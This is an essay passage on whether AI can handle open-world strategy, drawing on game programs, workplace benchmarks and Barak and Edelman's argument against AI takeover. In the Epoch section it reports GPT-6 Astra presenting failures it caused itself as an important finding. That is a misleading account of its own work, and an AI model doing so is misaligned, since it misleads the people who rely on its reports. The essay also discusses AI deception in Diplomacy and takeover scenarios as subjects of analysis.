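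Language models raise a similar difficulty, because they learn from human-written text and predict its next word far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that such tasks are too simple and that learning becomes infeasible in more complex situations. But the theorem doesn't specify how complex, so it can't rule out success in situations as complex as those people handle.

The lower-bound claim fails for the same reason. Although perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, the need to handle every distribution may make it much harder.

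Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so human behaviour could include outputs of the scrambling functions used in cryptography, which no program can learn from examples alone. But if the data include the person's written steps or a description of the algorithm, the task may become easy. If the data hide a secret key, other people couldn't learn to predict the output either, so the failure wouldn't be specific to machines. A sound proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. It would also need to account for *inductive biases*, the built-in preferences that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem hasn't ruled out human-like AI, not that such AI is possible.

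The way children learn is a reason to doubt that such a proof exists. They learn to behave like people within a couple of decades, from far less text than a language model receives, so the task is feasible for a learner with the right biases. But evolution took a very long time to produce those biases, and engineers might not find equivalent ones quickly.

Even a successful repair would not answer Naam's question, because the theorem is about how closely a system resembles people, not how capable it is. AlphaZero learned Go without human games and became stronger than every human player, but it would do badly on a test of whether it plays like a human.

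## From well-specified problems to open-world strategy

AlphaZero could learn Go without human games because the rules specify which moves are legal and who has won. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has no such rules. Its decision is an example of *open-world strategy*, in which the planner doesn't know in advance which moves are possible, how the world will respond or how to measure success.

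### What the solved cases had

Five features helped programs with the earlier problems. A market entry has them only partly or not at all.

| Feature | A solved case | A company entering a market |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of moves | A Go player places a stone on an empty point or passes | The company can hire, buy a rival, lobby the council or change its product |
| Stated goal | The shortest tour | Profit this year, market share or survival |
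| Cheap verifier or simulator | A program can check a formal proof | Results arrive over years, and luck affects them |
| Many trials | Millions of games of self-play | Usually one entry per market |
| Instances like earlier ones | Most natural proteins have relatives in the databases | Rivals, prices and laws have changed since the last entry |

A program can do without one of these features if it has plenty of another. Checking a predicted protein structure is expensive, for example, but AlphaFold could learn from a large archive of measured structures. Market entry is difficult because all five features are scarce.

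### A meal-delivery company

Suppose a company that delivers meals is considering a city where one rival already operates. Once it has a day's orders, planning the van routes is a job for a solver. So is staffing. If $d_h$ is the number of workers the company needs in hour $h$, and $x_s$ is the number it puts on shift $s$ at a cost of $c_s$ each, an integer program minimises

$$\sum_s c_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \text{ covers } h} x_s \ge d_h \ \text{ for every hour } h.$$

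Pricing is easy too if the company knows how demand depends on price. Say each meal costs \$8 to make and deliver, and customers order $2{,}000 - 100p$ meals a day at a price of $p$ dollars. The daily profit before fixed costs is $(p-8)(2{,}000-100p)$. It is highest at \$14, where the company sells 600 meals and makes \$3,600. After paying \$2,500 a day for the kitchen and vans, it keeps \$1,100.

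But the rival may respond by cutting its own prices. If demand then falls to $1{,}400 - 100p$, the best price is \$11, and the company loses \$1,600 a day. Let $q$ be the probability of this price war. Entry makes money on average only if

$$1{,}100\,(1-q) - 1{,}600\,q > 0,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 41%. The solver has found the best price in both cases, but it can't supply $q$. Better routes don't help much either. If they cut the cost of a meal by 2.5%, to \$7.80, the threshold rises only to 44%. An executive who thinks that $q$ is somewhere between 20% and 60% still doesn't know whether to enter.

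The calculation also leaves out anything the company didn't think of. The rival might sue, copy the menu or offer to buy the company. And the calculation assumes that the goal is profit in this city, when the company might accept a loss here to stop the rival from expanding elsewhere.

### Hidden hands and hidden pieces

The company doesn't know its rival's intentions, much as a card player doesn't know the opponent's hand. Games with hidden information isolate this difficulty because their moves, goals and rules are fixed.

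A chess program can judge a move by the position it leads to. In poker, the value of a bluff also depends on how often the player bluffs. Suppose a player bets one chip when the pot contains one chip. An opponent who calls wins two chips against a bluff and loses one against a strong hand. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent should always call, and if less often, always fold. So a program has to find the right frequency of bluffs, which it can't do by looking at one hand alone.

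In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Its successor Pluribus played the six-player game. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which developed it with Facebook, Pluribus beat 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it and lost.

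Brown and Sandholm concluded in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus was stronger than top professionals. *Playing the Player* (2025) calls the trial contentious because Pluribus's actual winnings were negative. Its positive score came from AIVAT, a statistical method that tries to remove the effect of luck. Such an adjustment is reasonable, since poker results are very noisy. The trial had a twelfth as many hands as the Libratus match, so its average result per hand has about 3.5 times as much random error, if single hands vary equally. Still, the evidence that Pluribus was stronger depends on the adjustment.

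Stratego, a board game in which players secretly arrange 40 pieces and try to capture the enemy's flag, hides far more information than poker. There are over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The best poker programs kept track of every hand a player might hold, which is impossible in Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that trains one network to propose moves and predict results, and another to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples some likely arrangements instead of tracking them all, plays out candidate moves against each, and shifts its strategy towards the moves that do best.

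Hidden information can also stop self-play from settling on a strategy. A program that learned rock–paper–scissors by beating its latest self could cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. Sokota and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with a heavy penalty on extreme strategies and large changes to the network, then gradually reducing both.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, but the attackers that beat KataGo had far more practice games, so Ataraxos may still have undiscovered flaws.

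Long games aren't an obstacle in themselves. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as feedback. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. But the training used a simulator that produced over 40 million frames per second on a single processor, and Sokota and colleagues also limit their claim to problems with fast, accurate simulators. The meal company has no such simulator of its rival. A Stratego player knows which 40 pieces the opponent has but not where they are, while a rival company may have a plan that no one has listed as a possibility.

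### Winning at Diplomacy without persuading anyone

Diplomacy adds private negotiation before each round of moves. Seven players control European powers before the First World War. Alliances help, but only one player can win outright, so players also have to judge when to break them. Meta's program Cicero, introduced in 2022, combined a language model with a strategic planner. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

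In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether negotiation was the reason. They first ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played one another and only three could send messages. In the most successful setting, messages brought an estimated 0.2 extra supply centers, the territories that decide the game, compared with 2.8 for playing as France instead of Russia. The true effect of messages could have been zero.

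Cicero won 20 of 24 further games with people through better tactics. Players wrote down their intended moves before talking, which let Wongkamjan and colleagues see when a conversation changed someone's mind. Cicero was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could also reliably tell that it was a machine.

A company can't count on tactics alone to make up for poor negotiation, as Cicero's did, because it isn't playing on a fixed board. But Cicero is an old system, so its weakness in negotiation is weak evidence about current language models. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites several studies in which models negotiated better after practising against themselves with feedback.

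### Simulated workdays

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary business. Eighteen models worked through simulated nine-hour days, following an organisation's rules without constant direction as their responsibilities changed. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the others completed fewer than 20%.

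If each day were independent, an agent with a 69.6% success rate would complete a five-day week without a failure only 16% of the time, and a market entry lasts for years. This calculation understates the agent's chances if it can repair one day's mistake the next. Its long-run success then depends on whether it notices mistakes and learns from them.

The evidence on AI and open-world strategy is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, runs a test called EBR-bench in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from this experience. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But that improvement came from new generations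 of models, and a company in a new market needs a planner that improves from month to month by learning from experience.

### Epoch's own work

In October 2026 Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

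The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It took a person who understood the experiment's purpose to catch this mistake, whereas a proof checker would have caught an equally basic one in a proof.

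Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a new round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference would badly limit a planner, which might reject a better strategy in favour of its own.

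The "none on any task" result understates what the models can do. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Two Claude models also matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. None of this work is strategy in the full sense, since nobody had to commit money for years based on it.

Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His definition deliberately excludes dealing with other people, which is a large part of entering a market.

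### Does a long horizon favour people?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior computation would help much less with long-term strategy than with short-term tasks. They accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science. But people will have those AI tools too, so Barak and Edelman doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

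Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. They expect strategies that depend on long chains of moves and countermoves to lose their advantage over simple ones as the time horizon grows, as elaborate models do in weather forecasting.

Barak and Edelman also point to cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. However, in the same data the executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 for the smallest firms. Boards also choose leaders for experience and connections. The gap between two groups of people is also weak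 evidence about a machine that might differ from both by far more.

Training is another problem for AI that plans over the long term. If a program gets feedback only at the end, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, it gets through 50 steps only about 0.5% of the time. Game programs get around this by playing millions of games and, when necessary, returning to an earlier position, which is impossible in a real market. The Stratego and Generals.io results are consistent with this, since both programs learned long games from simulated games that were easy to repeat.

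Two readers objected in the comments on the essay. One wrote that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. That is a fair criticism of the confident title. But the AI would also need grounds for believing that its strategy would work before carrying it out, and chaos removes those grounds.

The other reader denied that science is short-term work. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it, while many companies care mostly about the next quarter. This objection is better because it separates how long a project takes from how hard it is to judge. Mathematicians could check Perelman's proof when it was finished, and they can check individual lemmas along the way. AI's mathematical successes in 2026 suggest that long projects are manageable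 when such checks exist, but they don't show what happens when nobody can tell for years whether a step was good.

### Changing the problem

A planner that can't predict the future may be able to choose a plan that depends less on what happens. Gwern lists changing the problem as one way around a hard problem, and quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "we may control the future but have no knowledge of it".

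The meal company has several such plans. Suppose it expects to operate for 1,000 days and thinks there is an even chance of a price war.

| Plan | No price war | Price war | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a long lease and enter | +\$1,100,000 | −\$1,600,000 | −\$250,000 |
| Gather data: run a \$100,000 pilot, enter only if the rival doesn't react | +\$1,000,000 | −\$100,000 | +\$450,000 |
| Tolerate error: rent monthly for \$400 a day more, leave after 60 days of price war | +\$700,000 | −\$120,000 | +\$290,000 |
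| Control the outcome: sell 600 meals a day in advance at \$13 | +\$500,000 | +\$500,000 | +\$500,000 |

The first plan pays off only if the probability of a price war is below 41%. The monthly rental pays off at any probability up to 85%, so the company no longer needs a precise forecast. This weakens the argument from chaos, which matters most for plans that have to predict every countermove.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. The rival might ignore the pilot and attack later, and too many customers might refuse to pay in advance. Getting customers to sign takes persuasion, and Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help little with that, comparing it to talking a dog out of a bone.

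Pilots, short leases and advance orders are also standard business practice. They show how a planner can cope with uncertainty, but an AI would have an advantage only if it found better versions or used them more widely. It might run small trials in 50 cities at once and compare the results daily, but no amount of computing speed would let it finish a three-month trial in a week.

### What would count as transfer

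Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* asks whether AI can move from narrowly scoped tasks to "messier, open-ended jobs". Another superhuman game program that learned from a fast simulator wouldn't settle this question, and neither would hundreds more proofs or a higher score on simulated workdays by a model trained on the same simulation. Those results would only show that AI can solve more closed problems.

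Investors could test AI-run companies against human-run ones directly by assigning new ventures at random, half to an AI and half to human executives with the same AI tools, and fixing the measure of success beforehand. The test would be expensive. If the true success rates were 50% for human-led ventures and 65% for AI-led ones, investors would need about 170 ventures in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A single profitable AI-run business would be weak evidence, especially if nobody reported the ones that failed.

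Forecasting tournaments are cheaper to run, and they test the claim about horizons directly. Organisers ask about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. They often grade forecasts with the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If Barak and Edelman are right, any lead that AI has over experienced human forecasters should shrink as the questions move from a week ahead to a year ahead. A lead that stayed the same would count against their claim, though a good forecaster may still be poor at inventing plans.

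A model would show transfer to professional work if it met the employee standard at organisations whose tasks its developers had never seen, without anyone first rewriting those tasks to suit it. It would also need to cope when the goal changed halfway through a task.

Simulators could still help AI learn open-world strategy. Researchers could train agents to run simulated companies, then put them in charge of real ones without further training. If the agents that did best in simulation also did best in real markets, strategists would have the easy source of practice they now lack, and the methods that worked for Stratego might work in business too. But rivals would adapt to those agents, so the simulator would need regular updates to stay accurate.
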